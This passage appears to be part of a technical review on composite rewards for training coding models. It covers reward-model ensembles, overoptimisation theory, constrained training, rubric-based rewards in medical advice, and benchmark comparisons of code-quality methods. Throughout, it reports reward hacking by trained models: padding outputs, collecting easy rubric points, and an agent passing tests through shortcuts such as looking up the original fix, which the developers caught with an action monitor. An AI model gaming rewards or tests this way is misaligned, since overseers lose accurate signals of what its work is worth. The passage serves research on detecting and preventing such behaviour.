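| Any number with an error correlation of 0.8 | above 0.8 | below 56% |

Using four scorers is much better than using one if their errors are independent. If their errors are similar, the improvement barely justifies the extra computation, and adding more scorers like these can never bring the share up to 56%.

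Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models in a chat experiment based on Gao and colleagues' design. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

- **Mean:** R = the average of the five scores
- **Worst case:** R = the lowest of the five scores
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** R = the average − λ × the variance of the five scores

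The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules limit the damage from one badly mistaken model. Suppose all five models give a clear program a score of 2. Another program contains a misleading comment, and one model gives it 6 while the other four give it 1.5. The mean ranks the misleading program first, by 2.4 to 2. The worst-case rule gives it 1.5, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 0.78, so both rank the clear program first. But if the comment raises all five scores to 6, every rule ranks the misleading program first.

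With best-of-n sampling, all three ensemble rules (mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted) improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, quality still fell eventually when the mean was used, but not with the other two rules. With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

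The five models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They were therefore likely to share many errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with their own ensembles. Dai and colleagues later tried the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules with four reward models and a 7-billion-parameter policy, and still saw overoptimisation. They may have tuned the ensembles less carefully because they were comparing them with their own method, but shared errors on unfamiliar outputs would also explain the result.

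For code, developers can combine scorers that work in different ways, such as a learned security model, a static analyser and a set of attacks on the running program. All three estimate security, but they probably share fewer mistakes than five copies of one model would. For example, a code comment saying that the code is safe might raise the learned model's score, but it won't stop an attack from overwriting a file.

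Dai and colleagues' own method keeps the policy close to the reward model's training data. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in that data, then assign a very low value to any token with a low predicted probability. In their experiments, this prevented overoptimisation with all three sizes of proxy and gave the highest gold scores. For code, the method could also steer the policy away from a good algorithm that is missing from the training data. They used one reward model at a time and suggest extending the method to several in future work.

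### Adding different qualities

Penalising disagreement makes sense only for scores that should agree. If five models give the same program different readability scores, some of them must be wrong. But a program's scores of 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for security may both be right, and the gap between them doesn't measure uncertainty. A developer who wants to use this penalty needs a separate ensemble for each quality.

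Adding scores for different qualities doesn't cancel errors the way an ensemble does. Suppose four unrelated qualities each have a variance of 1, and the error in each score also has a variance of 1. The average of the four true qualities then has a variance of 0.25, and so does the average of the four errors. This means 50% of an advantage in the composite is real, the same as for one scorer of one quality. To reach 80%, the developer would need four independent scorers for each quality, or 16 in total.

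A reward that combines more qualities leaves less out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why this matters, using a model in which a person values L attributes of the world but the reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those run out, improving one attribute means giving up some of another.

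Suppose a developer values speed, readability and security equally but rewards only the first two. All three take time and effort, so the example caps the sum of their squared scores at 100. No score can be negative. The table shows one way the scores could change as training raises the reward.

| Stage of training | Speed | Readability | Security | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
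| Start | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| No spare resources left | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 17.1 |
| All three equal | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, training improves the code without making it less secure. It then trades some security for speed and readability, which is worthwhile for a while. After the third stage, each further trade does more harm than good, but the reward keeps rising until security reaches zero. By then, the code is worse than it was before training.

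Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. In any other state, the optimiser could lower a missing attribute further to increase one that the reward counts, however small the increase. This would explain why Yao and colleagues saw security collapse in database code when they rewarded only test results, even though restoring it barely reduced correctness.

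How bad the result can get depends on how far the missing attribute can fall. Under certain conditions, the person's total value can drop below any chosen level if the attribute's lower limit is low enough. Roughly, this holds when changing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each further gain in an attribute adds less value or requires giving up more of the others. Poor security may do little harm in a private script, but in an archive function on a hospital's server it could do far more harm than any gain in speed could offset.

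The theorem assumes that the optimiser runs until it reaches the highest possible reward, and that it can always give up some of an attribute missing from the reward to gain more of one that is included. Real training often stops much earlier, and many qualities of code improve together, so a missing quality won't always collapse. But the result applies to any number of missing attributes. Adding security to the reward in the example would protect security, but training could then worsen something else, such as memory use or compatibility with older systems.

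The paper also analyses two remedies. The first requires the optimiser to leave missing attributes unchanged. In the example, this would stop training at the second stage, with a true value of 17.1. The requirement is difficult to enforce when nobody has listed or measured those attributes. A KL penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages all change, not just change in the missing attributes.

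The second remedy is to update the reward during training. The person rewards whichever attributes currently gain the most value from a small improvement, relative to the resources it uses. In the example, the person rewards speed and readability until all three scores are equal, and should then stop or change the reward. The guarantee requires an optimiser that wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. Code developers could do the same by pausing training to check several qualities, provided they think to check the one that is getting worse.

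### Holding each score to a target

If each component is useful only up to a point, a developer can try to stop raising it at that point. Transformations with diminishing returns, such as the log-sigmoid, weaken the incentive to raise a score that is already high. A constraint instead sets an explicit target.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for these targets in a small dialogue experiment. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers averaged several other measures of language quality and treated the average as the true score.

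When the team trained on either reward alone, the true score rose and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak the proxy point. They fitted a surface to the results to predict the true score for each combination of the two rewards. The highest point on this surface was at different reward levels from the two proxy points, so the best level at which to stop increasing one reward depended on the other. For code, this suggests that a readability target that is safe when a run rewards only readability may be wrong once the reward also includes speed. The evidence is limited, because it comes from two rewards and one small model, and no policy had reached the predicted best point.

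To train towards the targets, the team used a Lagrangian, a standard way to turn constraints into adjustable weights:

L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + μ₁(v₁(π) − θ₁) + … + μₙ(vₙ(π) − θₙ)

Here v₀ is the main objective, which in two of the team's versions is to stay close to the starting policy. Each vᵢ is the policy's average score on component i, θᵢ is the target for that score, and μᵢ is its weight. Training updates the policy to increase L and the weights to reduce it, so a component's weight rises while its score is below the target and falls once it is above.

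Suppose the target for security is 0.9, the policy's current average is 0.8, and each update changes the weight by half the gap. The weight on security then rises by 0.05. If the average later reaches 0.96, the weight falls by 0.03. The weight stops falling at zero if the target is only a minimum, but it can go below zero if the score must stay exactly at the target, so that overshooting lowers the reward.

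Moskovitz and colleagues report that constrained training improved the true score. They also developed a way to search for the targets within a single run by periodically measuring the true score. Both approaches to finding targets require some access to a trustworthy measure of quality, so they can't help with a quality that nobody can evaluate.

Code reward components need different constraints. If the tests are sound, correctness needs only a minimum, because there is no reason to stop a policy from passing more of them. An upper limit makes sense for a learned readability score if very high scores tend to come from the scorer's mistakes. These constraints apply to averages, which can hide individual failures, so a developer who needs every program to be secure still needs a gate on each output.

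Dai and colleagues raise a more basic objection. When they tested constrained training with a single reward model, the proxy score stayed near its target but the gold score kept changing. The policy's behaviour can change while its score stays the same, because many different outputs have the same score. For example, a policy's readability score could stay at 0.8 while the policy gradually replaces clear structure with reassuring comments. A target chosen from one training run may therefore not be the best stopping point in another. Dai and colleagues ran this test as a comparison for their own method, but the objection applies to any constraint on an imperfect score.

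Dai and colleagues also found constrained training unstable. The weights respond to what the policy has already done, so a weight can keep rising until the policy overshoots the target, then fall until the policy drops below the target again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which one side tries to raise a quantity and the other tries to lower it. In the simplest version, with an update size of 0.1, the two sides circle the solution and move about 0.5% further from it at each step, which leaves them 64% further away after 100 steps. The average over all the steps can still approach the solution, but developers usually release the final model, not an average of every version from training.

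The paper's method uses fixed weights for the qualities to maximise and adjustable weights for those that must reach a minimum. At each step it predicts how the policy and the adjustable weights will change, then uses the prediction to correct the actual update. The paper proves that the final policy converges to the best one that meets the constraints, if training can adjust the probability of every output directly. A neural network can't do this exactly, so for one the proof guarantees only that training ends near that policy. The proof also requires that some policy can exceed every minimum, which may not be true if a developer sets demanding targets for both speed and security. Even a policy that meets every constraint can still write insecure code, because the constraints use the reward models' scores and the security model can score that code too highly.

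## How trained models exploit a composite reward

Training can raise a composite reward without improving the code. The policy may gain points on the easy components while its score on the hard one stays the same. It may fail the most important requirement and make up the lost points on others. Or it may add material that one component rewards and no other penalises. There is direct evidence from code for the first and third behaviours. The most careful experiment on the second concerns medical advice, so how far it applies to code is a matter of judgement.

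### Collecting the easy components

Suppose the reward for an archive function is the sum of three scores: 1 if the output contains any code, 1 if the code parses, and the share of tests it passes. Before training, the averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05, for a total of 1.15. If training raises the first two to 1 and leaves the third unchanged, the total reaches 2.05, but the functions still fail 95% of their tests on average.

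*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same pattern in the diffusion-model experiments discussed earlier, where extra rewards mostly lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score and raised Dream-Coder's. The format reward (whether the output contains code) and the syntax reward (whether it parses) rose early and levelled off, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. Rewards for similarity to a known solution and for a static analyser's score raised the total further, with little change in the test reward. The paper calls this reward dominance and suggests careful weights, normalisation or a gate.

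A component's share of the total reward only partly reflects its influence on the updates. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so the format and syntax rewards hardly affect training once they have levelled off, though they still make the total misleading to monitor. Before then, while some programs still fail to earn them, they can pull the policy away from correctness. Similarity and static-analysis scores can do so for longer because they keep varying.

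The final scores don't fit a simple pattern of dominance either. The table shows DiffuCoder's results after training on hard problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems. On every benchmark, a problem counts as solved only if all three sampled programs pass its tests.

| Training reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
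| Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Similarity to a known solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Static analysis | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Format + tests | 48.0 | 58.9 | 8.9 |
| Format + syntax + static analysis + tests | 54.1 | 60.1 | 10.8 |

The model trained on both the tests and the format reward did worse on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench than either model trained on just one of them. The format reward crowding out the tests would not explain this, because the model should then have resembled the one trained on format alone. The team used one random seed, so chance may explain part of the drop.

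### When an easy reward beats the tests

Another result in the table complicates the case against easy rewards. Static analysis alone gave 67.1 on HumanEval, 13 points more than the test reward, although it never ran a program. The analyser was Pylint, which scores Python code out of 10 and deducts points for both errors, such as undefined names, and poor style. Ouyang and colleagues divided that score by 10 and applied it only to code that parsed.

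The test reward was close to zero throughout training. When all ten programs for a prompt fail every test, the test reward can't distinguish between them, but their Pylint scores can still differ. Pylint detects some real bugs, such as undefined names, so it can provide a useful signal in these cases.

However, the format reward, which contains no information about what the code does, reached 65.2, so most of the 13 points can't come from the analyser's knowledge of defects. Training on rare, noisy test successes may have made the model worse, but we can't check because the tables give no score for DiffuCoder before this training. The analyser's lead was below one point on the other two benchmarks. With Dream-Coder, the lead was 1.8 points on HumanEval, and the LiveCodeBench score stayed very low, at 4.0 compared with 3.6.

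On training problems of medium difficulty, composites did better, giving DiffuCoder its highest scores in that setting on LiveCodeBench and MBPP. An easy component seems to help most when the main reward rarely varies and hurt most when the main reward is already working. A developer can check which case applies by measuring how often the tests give different scores to programs in the same group.

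### Making up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B to give medical advice. The reward came from a rubric, a checklist of written criteria for each question, and a language model judged which criteria an answer met. The standard reward is a weighted sum, so each criterion adds a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, and a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as recognising an emergency.

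The team measured the results with a different judge. Coverage scores an answer on criteria written for that question, which is the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and the team kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

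One test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the referral not be buried in a long answer.

To test whether the sum itself was at fault, the team sorted each checklist into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or planning the examinations. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

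R = (W₁s₁ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

Here s is 1 if every criterion in a group holds and 0 otherwise, W is the total weight of the group's criteria, and K is the number of groups.

Suppose a group has three criteria with a weight of 1 each. The model gives the right emergency advice 20% of the time and includes each of two simple reminders 50% of the time, independently. Under the plain sum, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 points before the division. Under grouping, the same increase adds 0.03 points for a reminder (3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1) but 0.075 for the emergency advice (3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1), so the model gains most by improving the criterion it meets least often.

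The team's final method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause for a mistake, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail.

Before training the model, the team edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
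| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that loses its key recommendation but names one more item gains about six points, if the two effects simply add. Grouping removes the gain from naming the item but hardly changes how many points are lost by deleting the recommendation, probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups and had few points left to lose. At least at the start of training, grouping seems to help mainly by removing the reward for easy additions, and less by penalising a missing recommendation.

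### Length, judge, weights and KL penalty

Other changes to the training could have caused or fixed the fall in appropriateness, so the team tested several. The table shows the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
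| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Training on the sum made answers about four times as long. Halving the length limit shortened them by 42% but raised appropriateness by only about one point. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the points for formatting and duplicates didn't help either.

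The judge's reliability is a more serious concern, because a language model produced all of these scores. The same judge measured coverage and appropriateness, so a difference between judges can't explain why one score rose while the other fell. A judge from another model family gave much lower scores but ranked the trained models in nearly the same order. The team also showed the two judges pairs of answers without a checklist. The judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 66% and 94% of the pairs with a clear winner.

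A KL penalty of 0.04 restored most of the appropriateness under the weighted sum but left coverage less than two points above the untrained model's. The paper concludes that the penalty works only by stopping the model from learning. That is a fair reading of the weighted-sum results, but in the last row of the table, ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01 kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and still gained about four points of coverage.

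Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%. But asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric. An overall score lets strength on some criteria partly offset weakness on others, so strict groups can't be essential. Partial credit within groups also made no clear difference. In all these versions, no criterion earns a fixed number of points on its own.

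Even ProRubric's 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper treats this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers cover less. A developer who cared mainly about appropriateness would still have done better to skip the training. When the two judges had no checklist, they disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's.

### Adding material that no component penalises

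ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Passing one criterion in a group can't make up for failing another, but the reward adds the groups together, so a longer answer has more chances to complete a group. Unless a criterion penalises padding, the extra text doesn't lower the reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, blame reward hacking on missing penalties. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an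 answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether the answer was true or avoided a fault. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be bloated or subtly wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to the aggregation rule, but one of its experiments supports both explanations. The team added a single criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement on that measure was expected. Even so, the result suggests that developers should both penalise the fault the criteria missed and stop rewarding every item separately.

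Coding models pad their outputs too. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to build web pages and compared different judges as the reward. Under static judges, which looked at screenshots, source code or both, the models wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, which raised their scores. The team then used a judge that operates the page. A planner lists actions such as clicks and form entries, a browser carries them out, and a language model scores what happened. With this judge, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The judge still reads the source code, so it could in principle reward padding. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the shorter code was easier to maintain.

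Cursor describes a similar problem in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The reward for its coding agent covers correctness, brevity and coding style. During training, the model began leaving long chains of thought in code comments, and at times used the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor monitored the model for such behaviors and added rewards to discourage some of them. Cursor doesn't say which part of the reward caused the comments, but a comment can't fail a test, so the correctness reward alone didn't discourage them.

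Models can also make unnecessary changes to existing code. *PreciseCoder* (2026) traces excessive editing by debugging models to rewards based only on unit tests, under which a one-line fix and a rewrite of the whole function earn the same reward if both pass. Other methods penalise the number of edited lines, but this can make a necessary large repair score lower than a small, fragile one that also passes.

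Sometimes the added material is useful at first. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model learned to write software tools. In early training, tools with several helper functions let it answer more questions, so it wrote more of them. By the sixth step, it was writing elaborate sets of helpers in which no function had the name the tool's description required. The paper advises developers to enforce such requirements in code rather than rely on a judge's score.

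The size of this effect is unknown for readability and maintainability. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that program length affects comment density, complexity measures and possibly a judge's scores, and it found no code study that controls for length. If a readability reward makes programs longer and the judge's scores rise, the judge may simply prefer longer programs.

### What a test gate changes

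A developer can run code, unlike medical advice, and use the tests as a gate. As long as the tests require some real behaviour, this rules out the empty programs seen in earlier experiments and stops tidy comments from making up for lost files. A collapse in correctness as large as the one in medicine is therefore much less likely.

Code tests are also harder to satisfy superficially than many medical criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a checklist item earned points in medicine but not in science, where the criteria required derivations. In a broader comparison on four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Training on a weighted sum therefore doesn't always make outputs worse. Tests are probably closest to the science criteria, while a checklist of docstrings, type hints and error handling is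 closer to the medical criteria.

For tests, the closest parallel to the medical experiment is the choice between rewarding each test passed and rewarding only programs that pass them all. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found that partial credit gave the policy more feedback but did not reliably improve its final performance. Partly correct programs in the same group can push the update in conflicting directions, and passing more tests doesn't always bring a program closer to passing all of them. This problem is much milder than the medical collapse. Failing tests share a cause more often than unrelated medical criteria do, and a model can't pass many tests by mentioning the right words.

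A gate catches only the failures its tests check for, and a capable agent may find a way around them. When the Qwen team trained an agent to fix software issues with tests as the reward, 28.6% of its attempts on three benchmarks passed while using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. When the team monitored the agent's actions during training and penalised these shortcuts, the figure fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team also used the monitor to identify these clean passes, so any shortcut it missed would make the improvement look larger than it was.

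Once code passes the test gate, its quality scores can still offset one another. Suppose the tests contain no malicious archive, and the composite adds one point each for validating file names, writing a docstring, adding type hints and using short functions. A function that skips the validation can pass the tests and still earn three of the four points. Even if the security requirements were grouped, readability points could still make up for a failed security group, so essential security needs its own gate.

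Asking a judge to apply these joint requirements is risky. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, which accounted for about a third of the wrongly awarded criteria. The same error can occur when a judge must assess a group of requirements as a whole. For code, a program can avoid this by collecting a separate verdict on each requirement and checking that all of them hold.

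Some developers already use stricter combinations. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a language-model judge whose score is converted to pass or fail, alongside rule checks that can set the reward to zero. The team suspected that one judge would enforce some requirements poorly if it had to consider all of them, so it added separate graders for particular faults. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes removing a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. But if the criteria have equal weights and each is equally likely to remain, the average reward over many steps is the same as before. A criterion that is easy to satisfy still contributes its usual share of the reward on average, so this method addresses compensation less directly than grouping does.

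Few studies have trained coding models on rubrics and then measured anything beyond correctness. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and evaluated it on four benchmarks that measured only whether programs passed their tests. On two of them, scoring the whole answer against a rubric did no better than a method that used only tests. Assigning criteria to individual steps did slightly better than whole-answer scoring on all four. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used rubrics to choose among finished patches, and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used them to filter examples for supervised training. Both uses optimise less strongly against the rubric than reinforcement learning does, so a rubric that works well for selection may still fail as a training reward.

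## Testing whether the code has improved

Training a policy on a composite reward should raise the composite, because the training algorithm is built to do that. A rising reward curve therefore doesn't show whether the code has improved or the policy has found outputs that the scorers overrate. Checking the code with a tool that supplied part of the reward has the same weakness. If a developer rewards archive functions for having no Bandit warnings, a fall in warnings could mean that the functions now check file names properly, or that they contain the dangerous step in a form Bandit doesn't recognise.

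A measure can fail this way even if it works well on ordinary code. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Prashank Kadam rated 440 programs for readability and maintainability. Programs with fewer issues reported by an analyser usually got higher ratings (rank correlation −0.81). But one technique that worked directly on analyser findings left about half as many issues as a simple baseline, and human raters did not prefer its code. They rated it 0.14 points lower on average on a five-point scale, a difference within the margin of error.

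### What a sound test needs

The most important requirement is a held-out measure that works differently from the reward. Another static analyser may not be enough. Kadam counted issues with SonarQube, but SonarQube also imported reports from the analysers that some of the techniques used. For security, a better check is to attack the running program. For speed, counting processor instructions is much steadier than timing. In one study that Kadam cites, repeated timings varied by 12% and instruction counts by 0.03%. Readability is the hardest to check. Human ratings are still the standard, and a language-model judge needs to be compared with them before it is used. One set of judge scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with human ratings of Python code.

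Each quality also needs its own score. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), a study of programs submitted to LiveCodeBench, reports separate static-analysis indicators instead of a single composite. In Kadam's comparison of 13 current models, those that solved more contest problems also wrote more secure and maintainable code, with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value, but the correlation with efficiency was only 0.22. A developer who saw only an average of the four qualities might conclude that stronger models write faster code too.

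Evaluations should report quality scores for the correct programs alone as well as for all programs, because an empty program has no issues. Kadam recommends this, but the maintainability scores in the experiments cover all outputs. A technique that made programs fail more often could therefore look better partly because its failed programs were short.

A fair comparison also gives every method the same computing budget. Suppose a model writes an archive function, criticises it and revises it, and the revision is better than the first attempt. The model has used three calls, so the fair comparison is with the best of three independent attempts. Otherwise, the benefit of extra computation looks like a benefit of self-criticism.

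Finally, measuring correctness requires hidden tests that neither the policy nor any selection rule has used, on tasks published after the model's training data ends. The date matters because a model may have seen older tasks in training. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, but OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark in February. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

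### What published studies measured

Most studies fall short of these standards. Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, on making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 (11%) measured any of these qualities other than the one they were trying to improve. The share was similar among studies that trained a model, at 15 out of 124 (12%). Far more studies, 526 (84%), measured correctness.

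The studies report 561 cases in which a technique improved its target. Correctness also rose in 257 of these, and it stayed the same, fell or was mixed in 143. The studies did not report correctness for the other 161. These counts are approximate because a language model extracted the results and Kadam reviewed them. A second person checked a sample and disagreed with the recorded direction of change in about a fifth of it.

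There is even less evidence on learned reward models, which only five studies used to train a model to improve readability or maintainability. Kadam lists reward models among the little-studied areas for all three qualities. Themis's accuracy on pairs of programs is, on its own, weak evidence of how a policy trained on it would write code.

### A comparison at equal budgets

Kadam then tested ten techniques on four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and two of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters. Each technique had a budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 model calls per task, and Kadam ran every configuration three times. The benchmarks covered correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. Two language-model judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored readability and maintainability.

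The baseline was best-of-n sampling. Its ranker first discards programs that fail the example tests in the prompt. It then ranks the rest by a weighted count of findings from the analysers Pylint, Bandit and Safety, and keeps the top one. The ranker is therefore a composite with a correctness gate followed by a weighted sum.

Five of the other techniques were asking for quality in the prompt, planning before coding, self-criticism, a separate reviewer, and retrieving style guides or secure examples. With four calls, all five reduced maintainability issues compared with a single program, but most of that benefit came from the extra calls. Self-criticism produced 0.9 to 4.1 fewer issues per thousand lines than a single program, but 4.2 to 5.4 more than best-of-four. With one call, asking for quality increased the number of issues on all four models.

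An analyser feedback loop did much better on issue counts. It shows the model up to three findings at a time and keeps a revision only if the new code has fewer findings and passes the example tests. The other techniques that beat the baseline on these counts involved further training, which Kadam tried only on the Gemma models. One trained the model to imitate clean solutions, one trained it on pairs in which the preferred program had fewer findings, and one used GRPO with a reward for passing tests and having no findings.

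The table shows results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma. The CWEval benchmark tests whether programs are both correct and secure. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with many more tests. The new contests took place after the model's training data ended.

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score (1–5) | CWEval | HumanEval+ | New contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 26.5 | 3.74 | 49.5% | 96.1% | 27.7% |
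| Self-criticism, up to four calls | 24.6 | 4.21 | 48.0% | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Analyser loop, up to four calls | 10.2 | 3.94 | 56.3% | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Best-of-four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 55.4% | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| GRPO, then best-of-four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 56.2% | 88.3% | 28.1% |

The analyser loop left about half as many issues as best-of-four, but the judge rated its code half a point lower. On the other three models, the judge also scored the loop's code lower than best-of-four's, by 0.17 to 0.43 points. GRPO left a third fewer issues than best-of-four, with almost the same judge and CWEval scores.

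Kadam concludes that the loop and the trained models beat the baseline only on issue counts from their own analysers. This is nearly right, but there are two exceptions, both small compared with the improvements in issue counts. On the smaller Gemma, the judge rated the GRPO model's code 0.17 points higher than the baseline's, more than the margin of error, and the second judge also preferred it. The loop also produced less complex code than the baseline on gpt-oss-120b, although it produced more complex code on Opus 5.5.

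The GRPO result also depends on keeping the ranker after training. With one program per task, training lowered the larger Gemma's issue count only from 26.5 to 23.7. Best-of-four lowered it to 19.2 without any training, and the two together lowered it to 12.9. Training alone helped the smaller Gemma much more, lowering its count from 28.9 to 20.2. The combined result alone therefore doesn't show how much the policy itself has improved.

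The two tests of correctness gave different results. With GRPO, the larger Gemma scored 7.7 percentage points below its original single-program score on HumanEval+. On the new contests, no technique's score differed from the single-program score by more than the margin of error, about six points, for any of the four models. HumanEval+ is old enough that the models have probably seen its problems in training, and a model that already scores 96% has much more room to fall than to rise. Kadam's results don't show whether either explains the drop, but a large, general loss of programming ability would probably have appeared on the contests too.

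### When selection alone does harm

The baseline's results are the most relevant to composite rewards. As the baseline sampled more programs from the two Gemma models, the programs it selected had fewer issues but passed the hidden tests less often. The table shows Kadam's results for both models.

| Programs drawn | 31B: issues per 1,000 lines | 31B: HumanEval+ | 31B: CWEval | 26B: issues per 1,000 lines | 26B: HumanEval+ | 26B: CWEval |
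|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5 | 96.1% | 49.5% | 28.9 | 89.2% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 19.2 | 94.0% | 55.4% | 20.7 | 86.4% | 50.4% |
| 8 | 17.0 | 95.5% | 51.8% | 17.5 | 85.7% | 53.9% |
| 16 | 13.4 | 90.9% | 46.7% | 12.8 | 85.5% | 50.4% |

For the larger model, choosing from 16 programs, instead of taking a single one, halved the issue count but lowered the HumanEval+ score by 5.2 points. The CWEval score first rose by 5.9 points and then fell by 8.7. The model's parameters did not change, so all of these differences came from how the programs were sampled and chosen.

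A plausible explanation, which Kadam also suggests, is that a larger set of programs is more likely to include a very simple one that passes the example tests but is wrong. Suppose 90% of a model's archive functions are correct but have at least one minor warning. Another 5% are shorter and have no warnings, but lose any file inside a nested folder, which the example tests don't check. The last 5% fail the examples. If the model writes one function, it is correct 90% of the time. With four, there is a 19% chance that at least one is short and faulty, in which case the ranker will choose it. With 16, the chance is 56%, so the selected function is correct only 44% of the time.

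The ranker's correctness gate was too weak, and the analyser score then favoured some of the wrong programs that passed it. This differs from the failure of a weighted sum, where an empty program can win because its other scores compensate for its incorrectness. Sampling more programs gives such a ranker more chances to make the same mistake, as would be expected from the theory of selecting on a noisy score when the errors favour particular kinds of output.

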